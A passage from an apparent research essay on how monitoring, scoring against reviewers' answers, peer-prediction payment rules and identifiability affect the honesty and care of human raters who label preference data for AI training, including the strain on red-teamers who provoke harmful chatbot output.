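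Because the more detailed calls combined monitoring with feedback, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring. It offers little support for silent screen recording, which gives a worker no information about her work unless something goes wrong. Feedback may also add to workers' stress. In the studies Siegel and colleagues pooled, monitoring with feedback had a correlation of 0.27 with stress and only 0.05 with performance. Without feedback, the correlation with stress was −0.02.

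### What workers charge for being watched

Monitoring can change the labels by changing who does the work. In *The Hidden Costs and Benefits of Monitoring in the Gig Economy*, Liang and colleagues (2023) measured workers' willingness to accept monitored jobs on MTurk and Prolific, but not the quality of their work. On average, workers wanted an extra $1.80 an hour on MTurk and $1.60 on Prolific to accept monitoring, or 37.5 and 28.6 per cent of their usual hourly earnings. Disclosing the monitoring policy made workers more willing to accept the job only when the monitoring was light. Letting workers remove sensitive information did not significantly reduce their concerns about intensive monitoring.

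The MTurk figures imply that workers usually earn $4.80 an hour, so with the premium for monitoring, eight monitored hours would cost as much as eleven unmonitored ones. If a share q of workers click at random, n labels carry roughly as much information as n(1 − q)² careful ones. With 20 per cent clicking at random, eleven unmonitored hours are worth about seven careful ones. Monitoring would have to cut random clicking to about 6 per cent for eight monitored hours to match that. Platforms may not have to pay the premium, since many workers can't afford to refuse work without it, but then some of those who most dislike being monitored will leave.

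The people who leave may not be a random sample. Liang and colleagues found women more willing than men to accept monitoring, partly because they expected it to protect their pay. Good workers may also react badly, a risk that matters most to developers who pay for expert judgment. In *Are salespeople more effective when they're being monitored?* (George Mason University, 2025), the researchers Greenwood and Bellos warn that monitoring can lead star salespeople to disengage or look for other jobs. Jensen and colleagues cite a study of Liberian truckers in which closer monitoring worsened the performance of drivers who had been doing well.

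### From other jobs to preference labels

The results apply best to the parts of labelling that resemble the jobs in these experiments. A believable threat of monitoring probably discourages people from doing something else while the task is open, or from claiming time they did not work. It might also help with guideline tasks, where a supervisor can point to a rule that the worker missed. It probably helps less with opinion tasks, because a supervisor has no rule for judging a worker's preference wrong.

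The transfer is weakest where monitoring changes what people pay attention to. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 workers click at random and the rest split 60/40 in favor of answer A, which gets 58 votes. If monitoring reduces the random clickers to five, A gets 59.5 votes and the reward gap rises from 0.32 to 0.38. But some of the careful workers might now hurry to look productive and pick whichever answer is longer. If that is B, three such workers would be enough to bring A down to 57.7 votes and cancel the gain. With ten, A would get 53.5 votes and the gap would fall to 0.14.

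Red-teaming has a similar weakness. A platform can easily count attempts, but a worker who wants a high count can repeat tricks that already work instead of spending an hour on a new one. Eye tracking would make part of the reading visible, though a worker can move her eyes over a paragraph without thinking about it. van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance*, argue that decontextualisation, the reading of data apart from the circumstances that produced them, shapes how crowdworkers respond to surveillance. A worker who expects a platform to read a long pause as idleness has a reason not to pause. (Whether being identifiable makes people less candid about sensitive subjects is a separate question.)

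A platform could test all this fairly cheaply by recruiting people willing to work with or without monitoring and assigning them at random within one project. Comparing Outlier's monitored projects with its unmonitored ones would not be enough, because the tasks differ and workers who dislike monitoring can choose the unmonitored projects. Separate groups could receive silent recording, recording with an explanation, and feedback without recording, since existing studies tend to mix these together.

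To measure attention, some pairs could include an answer with a factual error that only a careful reader would notice. On the opinion pairs, where no answer is correct, the platform could check only whether the groups chose differently. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in A's share from 60 to 55 per cent, it would need about 1,500 independent choices in each group. NVIDIA's project collected more than 40,000 comparisons.

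## Does scoring raters against expected answers distort their reported preferences?

Monitoring software can show whether a worker is at her computer but not whether her labels are good, so platforms often compare them with a colleague's or reviewer's labels, or with an answer key. If the result affects her pay or access to work, she has a reason to consider the expected answer as well as her own preference.

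### How scores and timers decide who gets paid

Algorithms decide whether data workers get a task and sometimes what it pays, according to the researcher Ter Hoeven, whose team interviewed 137 data workers in Europe. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes the study. On open marketplaces such as MTurk, the people who post tasks, called requesters, often set their own qualification tests. For *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), Rothschild, Wang and colleagues interviewed 52 requesters and found that they relied on improvised qualification tasks and often had naive ideas about who the workers were.

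*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports that vendors in the United States often use automated systems to flag workers who miss a target, and may suspend them until they pass a new test.

When a platform sets a pass mark, a small difference in a worker's agreement rate can greatly change her chance of keeping her account. Suppose a platform reviews 20 of a worker's labels and suspends her if fewer than 16 match the reviewer's. If her honest labels match 75 per cent of the time, she has a 41 per cent chance of keeping her account. If guessing what the reviewer likes raises her match rate to 85 per cent, her chance doubles to 83 per cent.

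Many workers also have a time limit. A worker at Telus, a vendor that rates Google products, said in the study that someone who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task gets paid for five. On some Outlier projects, a task expired at the limit and the worker earned nothing. One red-teaming project there gave people two hours to make a model misbehave, and paid nothing if they failed. Time pressure probably encourages workers to guess which answer a reviewer would pick, since they can do that even when they have no time to check two long answers.

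### When guessing pays better than judging

Suppose a worker prefers answer B but thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the reviewer chose A. She passes 70 per cent of the time if she reports A and 30 per cent if she reports B. If passing is worth $5 to her, reporting B honestly costs her $2 on average. If reviewers check only one task in ten, the average cost falls to 20 cents.

She faces this temptation only if she knows something about the reviewer. Otherwise, her own liking for B is a reason to think the reviewer probably liked it too, so she does best by answering honestly. Workers learn what reviewers like from grades on earlier tasks. In an opinion task, the kind of feedback that improved the herders' photographs in Kenya could therefore teach people which opinions reviewers accept.

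Honest effort may do surprisingly little for her score. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, work out how often a worker agrees with an expert:

chance of agreement = ½ + cη/2, where c = 4(p − ½)(q − ½)

Here η is the share of items the worker treats carefully, p is the chance that a careful worker prefers A, and q is the chance that the expert does. If p and q are both 0.6, then c is 0.04. A worker who is always careful agrees with the expert 52 per cent of the time, and one who clicks at random 50 per cent. Their model does not include workers who guess, but we can add one who always reports A, the expert's likelier choice. That worker agrees with the expert 60 per cent of the time, more often than either of the others.

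On three of four real preference datasets, telling careful workers from careless ones took 100 to 500 reviewed labels per worker, even on optimistic assumptions. If each worker produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to redo a few hundred labels per worker every week. The fourth dataset needed far fewer because most of its comparisons had a clear winner.

### What conformity does to the reward model

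Of the 100 workers in the earlier example, 60 prefer A and 40 prefer B. If half of those who prefer B report A to pass review, the developer records an 80/20 split. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap rises from ln(60/40), or about 0.41, to ln(80/20), or about 1.39.

The language model may behave quite differently even though no worker has changed their mind. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. In the standard theory, training multiplies the ratio of A answers to B answers by exp(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model starts out giving the two answers equally often and β is 0.5. Honest labels would lead it to give A 69 per cent of the time. The conforming labels would raise that to 94 per cent, although the workers' own preference for A is only moderate.

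Careless clicking, by contrast, shrinks the gap. Conformity also improves the figures developers use to judge quality. Two randomly chosen workers agree 52 per cent of the time when everyone is honest, and 68 per cent when conformity moves the reported split to 80/20. A manager who watches only the agreement rate would think the labels had improved.

Workers can also be wrong about what reviewers want. If 60 of 100 workers prefer A, but 20 of those 60 mistakenly expect reviewers to favour B and so report B, the reported split becomes 40/60. The reward model then ranks B above A, even though most workers prefer A.

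### When conformity is the job

When raters are asked to apply guidelines, a rater may dislike a formal tone but pick the formal answer because the guidelines ask for it. Her label is still honest. She can learn from a well-trained reviewer's grade whether she understood the guidelines, and the developer has good reason to want her labels to move towards the reviewer's.

But the reviewer can misapply the guideline. If a worker spots a false claim and expects the reviewer to miss it, she can expect a higher score for ignoring it. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business described a similar problem to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, in which a reviewer without that expertise marked down the worker's response. Managers often told people to raise their average by doing more tasks rather than deal with an appeal. The worker also said the projects were subjective, though the company liked to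 call them objective.

### What workers say happens

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of those surveyed, 14 per cent said their employer's standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, 50 per cent called them somewhat unclear, and 36 per cent very unclear. Thirty-one per cent had been suspended, and 88 per cent of those went unpaid during the suspension.

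Unclear standards could make workers conform less or more. A worker who does not know what reviewers want cannot aim for it, but she may fall back on whatever seems safest, such as the answer she expects most people to choose.

Sixty-nine per cent of respondents had to meet average estimated times for their tasks, and more than half of those said the times were often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60 per cent at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason. Skipping may also bias the data if people skip the long answers.

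The survey can't establish how common these conditions are. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, where people with grievances may be easier to reach. Both organisations also campaign for better conditions. The questions covered working conditions in general, so the results don't show how many people changed a label to please a reviewer.

The most direct account of pressure on raters to change their answers comes from GlobalLogic, the contractor whose staff rate Google's AI products. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces an investigation by the journalist Varsha Bansal, who spoke to ten current and former workers there. One said that several people rated the same case and held a "consensus meeting" if their ratings differed. In practice, she said, the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing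 their answers.

This is one anonymous worker's account, and some people who change their ratings in such meetings have presumably heard a good argument. Casilli, a sociologist Bansal interviewed, says working together can improve accuracy, but people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the group. The ratings are no longer independent after such a meeting, so a developer who counts them as separate opinions will be too confident in the result.

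Others described time pressure. One worker's time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer, first heard that quality mattered more than quantity, but two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". In December 2024, according to a TechCrunch report that Bansal cites, Google told contractors to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise and instead rate the parts they understood and add a note. People who know little about a subject have more reason to rely on what others seem to think.

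Google replied that the ratings are one of many aggregated measures of how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, ratings that conform to expected answers would distort Google's assessment of its models more than the models themselves. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

Workers were already complaining about speed when Google's chatbot was called Bard. Bloomberg obtained instructions that set deadlines as short as three minutes for checking an answer, according to OSnews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked, underpaid*. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that the workers Bloomberg interviewed were employed by Appen and Accenture.

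Studies by Miceli and colleagues suggest why workers might stay quiet even when they aren't scored. Rothschild and colleagues cite these studies as evidence that requesters treat workers as possible sources of bias, and that platforms and requesters often ignore or silence workers. The studies support the idea that workers have little power to disagree, but they cover data annotation in general and don't measure how this affects preference labels.

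### Looking for conformity in the labels

Public datasets are little help in measuring this distortion. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that researchers typically see only the prompt, the candidate answers and the worker's choice. A label a worker gave to satisfy a reviewer looks the same as an honest one. High agreement among workers doesn't show that scoring distorted their choices, since they may agree because one answer is better.

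A platform could run a fairly small experiment to measure how much scoring makes raters conform. It would randomly assign raters to two groups, give both the same comparisons and time limits, pay one group a flat rate, and score the other against a reviewer's answers. If scoring moved the split between two responses from 60/40 to 80/20, about 80 independent choices in each group would usually be enough to detect the change.

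Asking everyone to predict the reviewer's choice would also help. If scoring makes people more careful, their labels should improve on items with a known error, whatever they predict. If it makes them conform, their labels should move towards their predictions, even when those predictions are wrong.

### Paying for agreement beyond what habit explains

Peer prediction rules pay each worker according to how her reports relate to her peers' reports. They are meant to make honesty the best-paid choice when nobody has an answer key. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) introduced an influential one. In its simplest version, a worker earns one point if she and a peer give the same answer on a task they share, and loses one point if her answer on a second task matches the peer's answer on a third.

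The subtraction removes the reward for agreeing out of habit. Suppose workers check chatbot answers for safety, 90 per cent of the answers are safe, and careful workers judge correctly 80 per cent of the time. A careful worker will call 74 per cent of the answers safe (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The table compares three strategies for a worker whose peers are all careful and honest.

| Strategy | Agreement on the same task | Agreement across different tasks | Average points |
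|---|---|---|---|
| Judge carefully and report honestly | 68% | 62% | 0.06 |
| Always say "safe" | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |

If the platform paid workers simply for agreeing with each other, always saying "safe" would earn more than honest work. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, always saying "safe" earns nothing, even if every worker does it. The platform can then set the payment per point high enough to make careful work worth the effort.

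The rule rewards some honest reports even when a peer will probably disagree. When a careful worker judges an answer unsafe, her peer will still call it safe 62 per cent of the time, because unsafe answers are rare and workers make mistakes. If the rule scored only agreement, she would do better to say "safe". But it uses each report twice, once to score agreement on the shared task and once in the subtraction for another task. Saying "safe" gains her 0.62 points on average and loses her 0.74, the rate at which peers call other answers safe, for a net loss of about 0.12. The honest report, "unsafe", gains 0.38 and loses 0.26, for a net gain of about 0.12.

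The protection fails for the worker who prefers B and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that her peer chose A. If the platform shuffles the answers, people choose the one labelled A about half the time overall, so the scoring subtracts 0.5 points whichever answer she reports. Before that subtraction, she expects 0.7 points for reporting A and 0.3 for reporting B, so she still does better by conforming. The subtraction cancels only the reward for a general habit, and she can still gain by knowing which answer most people like for this particular prompt.

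Dasgupta and Ghosh's assumptions exclude this case. They prove that if everyone works hard and reports honestly, nobody gains by deviating alone, and no other stable arrangement pays workers more. The proof requires that each task have one of two true answers and that workers who make an effort be right at least half the time. Workers also must not know who their peers are, so that they can't collude. Dasgupta and Ghosh acknowledge that where there is no underlying truth, people who report honestly may be in the minority. Many opinion tasks have no underlying truth.

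### Rules for comparisons and rankings

*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) later adapted the idea to comparisons. Its rule pairs a worker who compares answers A and B with two peers, one who compared B with a third answer, C, and one who compared A with C. If she reports that A is better, she gains when the first peer prefers C to B and loses when the second prefers C to A. The reasoning is that if A really is better than B, C should beat B more often than it beats A. The rule relies on the assumptions that everyone's choices reflect one underlying ranking, with some noise, and that nobody has a reason to expect one answer to win before reading them.

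*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) presents a simpler rule. Workers rank several answers, and a worker gains a point for every pair of answers that she and a peer put in the same order and loses one for every pair they order differently. This rule pays workers simply for agreeing, which the paper warns can lead people to suppress views they expect to be in the minority. It works here because the paper assumes that, whatever a worker has noticed about the answers, she believes a peer is more likely to share her ordering of any pair than to reverse it.

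That belief is reasonable for someone who has only read the answers. She may be one of the 40 who prefer B, but if she doesn't know it, she will still expect to score best by answering honestly. The belief is unreasonable for someone who knows that her taste is unusual, and the worker with the 70 per cent estimate violates the assumption. Feedback can make the problem worse, since she learns more from each grade about what her peers and reviewers prefer.

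Peer prediction usually also assumes that workers start with the same beliefs about how others will answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to AI models, calls this assumption unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using the method. It shows that a large and varied pool of participants can make up for differing beliefs, but does not test this with human raters.

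The 2026 rule does solve a practical problem with pass marks. Many earlier rules make honesty best only on average, which is enough for someone who wants the most money but not for someone who mainly needs to stay above a threshold. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed a stricter standard, under which honesty must give a worker at least as good a chance of reaching every possible score as any other strategy would. They found that no existing rule naturally met this standard without strong assumptions, and designed one that does for tasks with two possible answers. Chen and colleagues prove that their ranking rule also meets it if their assumption about beliefs holds and the peers are honest.

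Workers could still earn full marks by agreeing in advance to give the same ranking. The proposed remedy is to shuffle and rephrase the answers for each worker, which makes it harder to coordinate on a strategy like "always put the first answer on top". Rephrasing is risky for preference labels, because wording is often part of what people are judging. The tests used simulated rankings and an existing dataset of people's sushi preferences, so they don't show how paid workers would respond to the scoring rule.

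### Scoring only the clear cases

A platform can also avoid scoring workers on disputed items. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) propose paying a bonus to workers who do well enough on gold questions. They argue that these questions should have near-certain answers and look like the ordinary items. In experiments on Prolific, gold questions they chose from preference data revealed workers' behaviour better than instructed manipulation checks, a survey technique for catching people who don't read the instructions.

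When the answer to a test item is nearly certain, a worker's honest answer is usually the expected one, so a bonus for matching it gives little reason to misreport. But workers need to know that they are scored only on clear cases. Test items look like all the others, so a cautious worker who doesn't know this may give the expected answer on every item.

The form of the bonus also matters. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares a bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with the score. Both leave the developer somewhat worse off than if it could observe quality directly. As the number of checked items, n, grows, this shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the threshold bonus and 1/n for steadily rising pay. Going from 100 to 400 checked items would therefore cut it by about 56 per cent with the threshold bonus and 75 per cent with steadily rising pay. These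 rates describe incentives for effort, but steadily rising pay might also make conformity less tempting, since a rater could no longer lose her account over a single disagreement.

The same paper recommends scoring workers on whether they answer repeated comparisons consistently, instead of on whether they match an expert's choices. A worker with unusual but steady tastes can then score as well as anyone else, and she gains nothing by guessing the expert's choice. But someone who always picks the longer answer also gets a perfect score without reading either one.

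### Raters who want to change the model

Some raters may misreport their preferences to influence how the model behaves, whatever the effect on their pay. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that a single such rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group in the worst case. In their example, one rater who disagrees with all the others pulls the model away from what the rest want by exaggerating a preference about a feature that matters to nobody.

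Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any training method that removes all incentive to misreport may serve a group of k raters k times worse than the best possible model. The proof uses a classic theorem that a voting rule no voter can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Both kinds of rule can leave most people badly off. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that a manipulation-proof method with 100 raters would normally lose 99 per cent of the benefit.

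Their compromise estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median. Suppose five raters' labels imply weights of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 on formal language. The mean and the median are both 1. If the last rater exaggerates and raises her weight to 23, the mean rises to 5 but the median stays at 1. Under further assumptions, raters have little to gain by misreporting, and the result approaches the best model as the numbers of raters and labels grow.

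Paid workers probably have less opportunity to steer a model than these raters do. Many don't know whose model they are training, and one person's labels may have little effect among thousands. But they could plausibly want to steer it, since participants in Treiman and colleagues' experiments gave up money to teach an AI to be fair. Using the median would also require the developer to link each worker's labels with a persistent code and collect enough varied comparisons from her to estimate her preferences.

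## Are people less candid when they can be identified?

A persistent code lets a developer check a worker's reliability, but if the platform can match that code to a passport, someone could also trace an unwelcome opinion back to her. In decades of studies, survey researchers have found that people admit somewhat more about sensitive behaviour when their answers feel private, but that complete anonymity can also make them answer less carefully. No published experiment seems to have compared preference labels from identified and anonymous workers, so the survey research is the best guide available.

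### Promises of confidentiality

In a typical experiment, researchers ask everyone the same questions but vary what they promise about who will see the answers. *Confidentiality assurances and response*, a 1995 paper by Singer, Von Thurn and Miller, pooled such experiments and found that stronger promises improved response only when the questions were sensitive. Even then the effect was small, though it held up when the three researchers controlled for other differences between the studies.

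In an experiment by Singer on a survey with sensitive questions, the questions people skipped more often were all about behaviour, not attitudes. People who had been promised absolute confidentiality skipped these questions less often, in some cases by a statistically significant margin. The promise had no large or consistent effect on the quality of the answers. There were also signs that asking for a signature before the interview made people more guarded, and that the data were better when the signature came afterwards. Labelling platforms ask for a signature before work begins, often along with a passport scan.

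### What people tell a computer

In *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, Gnambs and Kaspar (2014) pooled 460 results from 48 samples of about 125,000 people in total, mostly adolescents and young adults. Each study asked about the same behaviour on paper and on a computer, where people tend to feel their answers are more private. The ratio in the table is the share who admitted the behaviour on a computer divided by the share who admitted it on paper.

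| Topic | Samples | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 48 | 1.19 | 1.11 to 1.28 |
| Sexual behaviour | 20 | 1.29 | 1.12 to 1.51 |
| Alcohol, tobacco and drugs | 38 | 1.17 | 1.07 to 1.26 |
| Delinquency | 12 | 1.14 | 0.98 to 1.35 |
| Abuse and suicide attempts | 17 | 1.07 | 0.96 to 1.20 |

A ratio of 1.19 means that if 10 per cent of people admit something on paper, about 12 per cent admit it on a computer. The effect is clear for sex and drugs, but the results for the last two topics could be due to chance. In the American studies, the computer made more difference for highly sensitive behaviours, such as using cocaine, than for smoking or drinking. It also made more difference when people answered alone (a predicted ratio of 1.61) than when others were taking the survey around them (1.18).

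Gnambs and Kaspar left out every study in which researchers could link sensitive answers to a particular person, so these figures don't measure the effect of being identified. They left those studies out because earlier work indicated that people are more candid on a computer than on paper only when they are anonymous. If that is right, a worker who has already shown the platform her passport may be no more candid on a screen than on paper.

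People may also care less about whether they can be identified than about who is likely to see their answers. Gnambs and Kaspar cite research in which people felt equally anonymous on paper and on a computer, but thought others were less likely to see what they had entered on the computer. They call the evidence on this inconclusive. A screen recorder could plausibly remove that sense of privacy even if nobody opens the images.

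Privacy seems to matter more when people admit to a particular act than when they describe what they are like. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires* pooled studies that used scales of personality, mental health and the tendency to present oneself favourably, and found almost no difference between answers given on computer and on paper (an effect of 0.01).

### The cost of complete anonymity

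*Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* (Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues, 2012) describes three studies of college students. Complete anonymity sometimes led the students to report more undesirable things about themselves, but it consistently made their answers less accurate. Anonymous students also did more satisficing, which means giving answers without much thought just to get through the questionnaire. These findings challenge the assumption, common among researchers, that more embarrassing admissions mean more honesty.

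The proposed explanation is accountability. Complete anonymity removes a person's reason to make herself look good on a questionnaire, but it also removes a reason to answer carefully, because a sloppy answer can no longer reflect on her.

Anonymity can raise admissions while lowering accuracy, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have used a certain drug. If they must give their names, all of them answer carefully, but only 40 users admit it. The measured rate is 4 per cent, and 940 people have answered correctly. Now suppose the survey is anonymous. Among careful users, 70 per cent admit it, but one person in ten answers yes or no at random. The 900 careful people include 90 users, of whom 63 say yes, and the 100 careless people add 50 more. The measured rate is now 11.3 per cent, much closer to the true 10 per cent, but only 923 people have answered correctly, and 45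 of the 113 who said yes have never used the drug.

Whether this matters depends on how a researcher uses the answers. The anonymous survey gives a better estimate of how common the drug is, but this is partly luck, because the false admissions happen to make up for the missing true ones. A researcher who needs to know which individuals used the drug would do better with the named survey. Reward models learn from individual comparisons, so developers can't assume that errors from carelessness will cancel out.

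Other studies that checked answers against outside evidence have linked privacy to more accurate answers. Gnambs and Kaspar cite two. University records showed that students hid bad grades less often in a web survey than on the telephone, and biological tests suggested that people reported drug use more accurately on a computer than on paper. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Lelkes and colleagues. Switching from paper to a computer changes who might see an answer but probably leaves people about as accountable as before, whereas complete anonymity also removes accountability.

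Accountability can even reduce the lies people tell to look good, if someone can check the facts. Political scientists have found that fewer people falsely claim to have voted when researchers say they will check public records. Researchers can't check a worker's stated preference between chatbot answers this way, because there is no public record of it.

### Dull tasks and sensitive tasks

If the accountability explanation is right, identifying workers should help most on dull tasks. A worker who compares two summaries of a printer manual has nothing to hide but may be tempted to skim, so anonymity would make the work less careful without making it more candid. On sensitive tasks, the developer has to weigh the extra care that identification encourages against the loss of candour.

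Suppose 60 of 100 workers prefer A, a blunt answer about a religious practice, to B, a more deferential one. If the workers are anonymous and 20 of them click at random, A gets 58 votes, as in the earlier example. If they are identified and careful, A also gets 58 votes when just two of the 60 choose B because A might look disrespectful. If 20 of the 60 do so, B wins. Random clicking could not make B win on average, however common it became.

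Carelessness is also easier to detect than a hidden opinion, so on sensitive tasks a developer should probably worry more about workers becoming less candid than about them becoming less careful, unless carelessness is very common.

Identifying workers only by a code may allow both candor and care. It keeps a worker's name from the people who read her opinions and probably preserves much of her accountability. The students in the anonymous groups had nothing to lose by answering carelessly, but a paid worker known only as 4172 can still lose her account. This is an inference, since Lelkes and colleagues studied complete anonymity, and a code works only if the worker believes her name is kept separate from her answers. A worker who reads in Scale's policy that customers may receive her name and the content she submits has little reason to believe that.

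### Judging political, sexual and religious content

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites work by Sap and colleagues, who found that annotators' beliefs and identities influence which messages they label as toxic. It adds that the same rater may judge differently when the conditions of the work change. Being identifiable is plausibly one such condition, but the paper does not test this.

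Some labels could reveal personal information about the worker. A gay worker in a country that punishes homosexuality might hesitate to mark a homophobic answer as harmful, especially if she must also write a justification. One label reveals very little, but she may make hundreds of such choices under the same code. If workers like her soften their judgments, the developer loses the honest opinions of those who know most about the harm.

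There are also reasons to expect a small effect. The questions people skipped in Singer's experiment were about what they had done, whereas choosing between two answers is more like expressing an attitude. Workers on guideline tasks can also say that the rules required their choice. Any effect of identification should therefore be easier to find on opinion tasks, where workers don't have that excuse.

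The nearest experiment on people who judge other people's work comes from academic peer review. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (2024) showed reviewers each other's names in some discussions of papers submitted to an AI conference and hid them in others. When 159 reviewers and senior reviewers rated their preference from −2 (strongly prefer names shown) to 2 (strongly prefer names hidden), the average was 0.35, a weak preference for hiding names. Data workers could well feel more strongly, because they may be visible to a company that controls their income, whereas these academics saw each other's names. The preference also doesn't show that anonymity would change anyone's judgments.

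A platform could test this directly by giving the same comparisons to two randomly chosen groups and telling one group that the client would see their names. Half the comparisons would cover sensitive topics and half neutral ones, with errors planted in some answers of both kinds. If identification mainly makes people careful, the named group should catch more of the planted errors on both kinds of topic. If it makes them guarded, their choices should shift only on sensitive topics. Suppose people normally split 60/40 between two answers on both kinds of topic, and identification lowers the preferred answer's share to 55 per cent on sensitive topics alone. The platform would need about 3,000 independent choices for each combination of group and topic type, or 12,000 in all, to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

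### Provoking harmful output under one's own name

Red-teamers have to write things they would normally be ashamed to write. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who adopts the coded language of white supremacists to test whether a model will produce racist content. They argue, mostly from research on other occupations, that playing such a role is harder on people than just reading the results, because it can change how they see themselves. Knowing that the victim is artificial may not fully protect red-teamers. Pendse and colleagues describe a virtual-reality version of Milgram's obedience experiment in which participants who gave electric shocks to a simulated learner showed physical signs of stress, even when the learner communicated only by text.

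People would probably hold back more if their names were attached. A log of racist prompts looks bad to anyone who doesn't know why the worker wrote them, so a cautious red-teamer might stick to milder attacks. This too is an inference, because no study seems to have compared named and unnamed red-teamers.

One recent experiment shows that people can be quite frank without being anonymous. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group many Koreans look down on. In recorded video calls, the participants spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots insult people like themselves. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. Many of the attempts drew on their own lives. One participant, a private tutor who had struggled to find work in a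 competitive neighbourhood, asked a chatbot to play a parent who interviews a tutor like him and then mocks him on the phone to a friend.

The participants had unusually good reasons to trust the people watching. They could stop at any time and keep their full pay, and the researchers removed identifying details from the data immediately and had support from a counselling psychologist. Nobody was likely to mistake the participants for bigots, since they were the targets of the insults. A worker who writes abuse about somebody else's religion for an unnamed client has none of these advantages. The study also had no anonymous group for comparison, so the participants might have gone further without the cameras.

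Red-teamers also have to be candid about what they find, and their bosses' wishes may matter more than whether their names are on the report. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or related work. One said his boss had hinted on the fifth day of a test that they should let the blue team (the system's defenders) win to avoid trouble later. Another was testing a weather-forecasting system when his team found a way to pause the sensors that fed it. Their managers, who he said "want the blue team to win," were furious and ordered them to stop.

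Both men worked for outside firms, so hiring outsiders did not free the tests from pressure. Removing names from the reports would not have helped much either. One red team in the study had four members, all part-time interns, and in a group that small everyone knows who found what. On a platform with thousands of red-teamers, replacing a worker's name with a code could hide her more effectively from the client's managers, but not from the platform, which decides whether she gets more work.

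### Complaining about guidelines or distress

Data workers are often afraid to speak about their conditions, and the most direct evidence on candour concerns this fear. For *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), the labour-rights organisation Equidem interviewed 113 data labellers and content moderators in four countries, but many others declined. *How NDAs Became the AI Industry’s Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee, 2025) reports that 75 of 105 workers approached in Colombia and 68 of 110 in Kenya declined to talk. Local organisers blamed secrecy agreements. Onyango, a young Kenyan labeller, said he could not even tell his family about his work.

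These refusals can't show how much of the silence comes from workers being identifiable and how much from the secrecy agreements themselves. The two are related, since a secrecy agreement is most frightening to a worker who thinks her employer could trace a leak to her. Some people may also have declined because they were busy or had nothing to complain about. Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee work with Equidem, which campaigns on these issues.

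Organisations that get workers to talk usually promise to protect their names. AWU-CWA and TechEquity kept most of the workers in their American study anonymous because of the risk of retaliation, though a few agreed to use their full names. In the introduction to their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, the two organisations told people that they would not have to identify themselves. Data Workers' Inquiry's *Unveiling The Invisible Lives of TikTok Data Workers in London* (2026) changed its interviewees' names for their safety. Workers have some reason to fear retaliation. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* describes retaliation against workers who push back, and cites moderators in Turkey who alleged that a TikTok contractor had fired them.

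None of these projects asked a comparable group the same questions with their names attached, so they can't measure how much anonymity added to candor. The finding by Lelkes and colleagues also applies to them, since people who fill in an anonymous survey about their employer may be more willing to report bad guidelines but less careful about the details, and hardly anyone can check their answers. A complaint about a guideline is easier to verify than most, because the platform can read the guideline. But the platform may still need to ask which task caused the problem, which is easier if the worker has left a code it can reply to.

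Distress is harder to verify, and people's answers may depend on who asks about it. Pendse and colleagues note that red-teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about their tasks, while those Zhang and colleagues interviewed for a separate study reported nightmares, guilt and intrusive thoughts. Perhaps people gave a more cheerful account to the company whose model they were testing. But the two groups and their tasks also differed, so the contrast is only weak evidence of this.

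Kim and colleagues measured distress before and after their 45-minute red-teaming session and found a large increase (a Cohen's d of 1.08, where 0.8 counts as large). Negative feelings rose by nearly as much. Individual self-esteem did not change significantly, and many participants found the work empowering. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or a feeling of shame, but 14 said the session was too short. The study had no comparison group, so there is no way to tell how much of the change came from the red-teaming. The participants also knew what the study was about and who would read their answers, which could have led them to overstate their distress as easily as to hide it.

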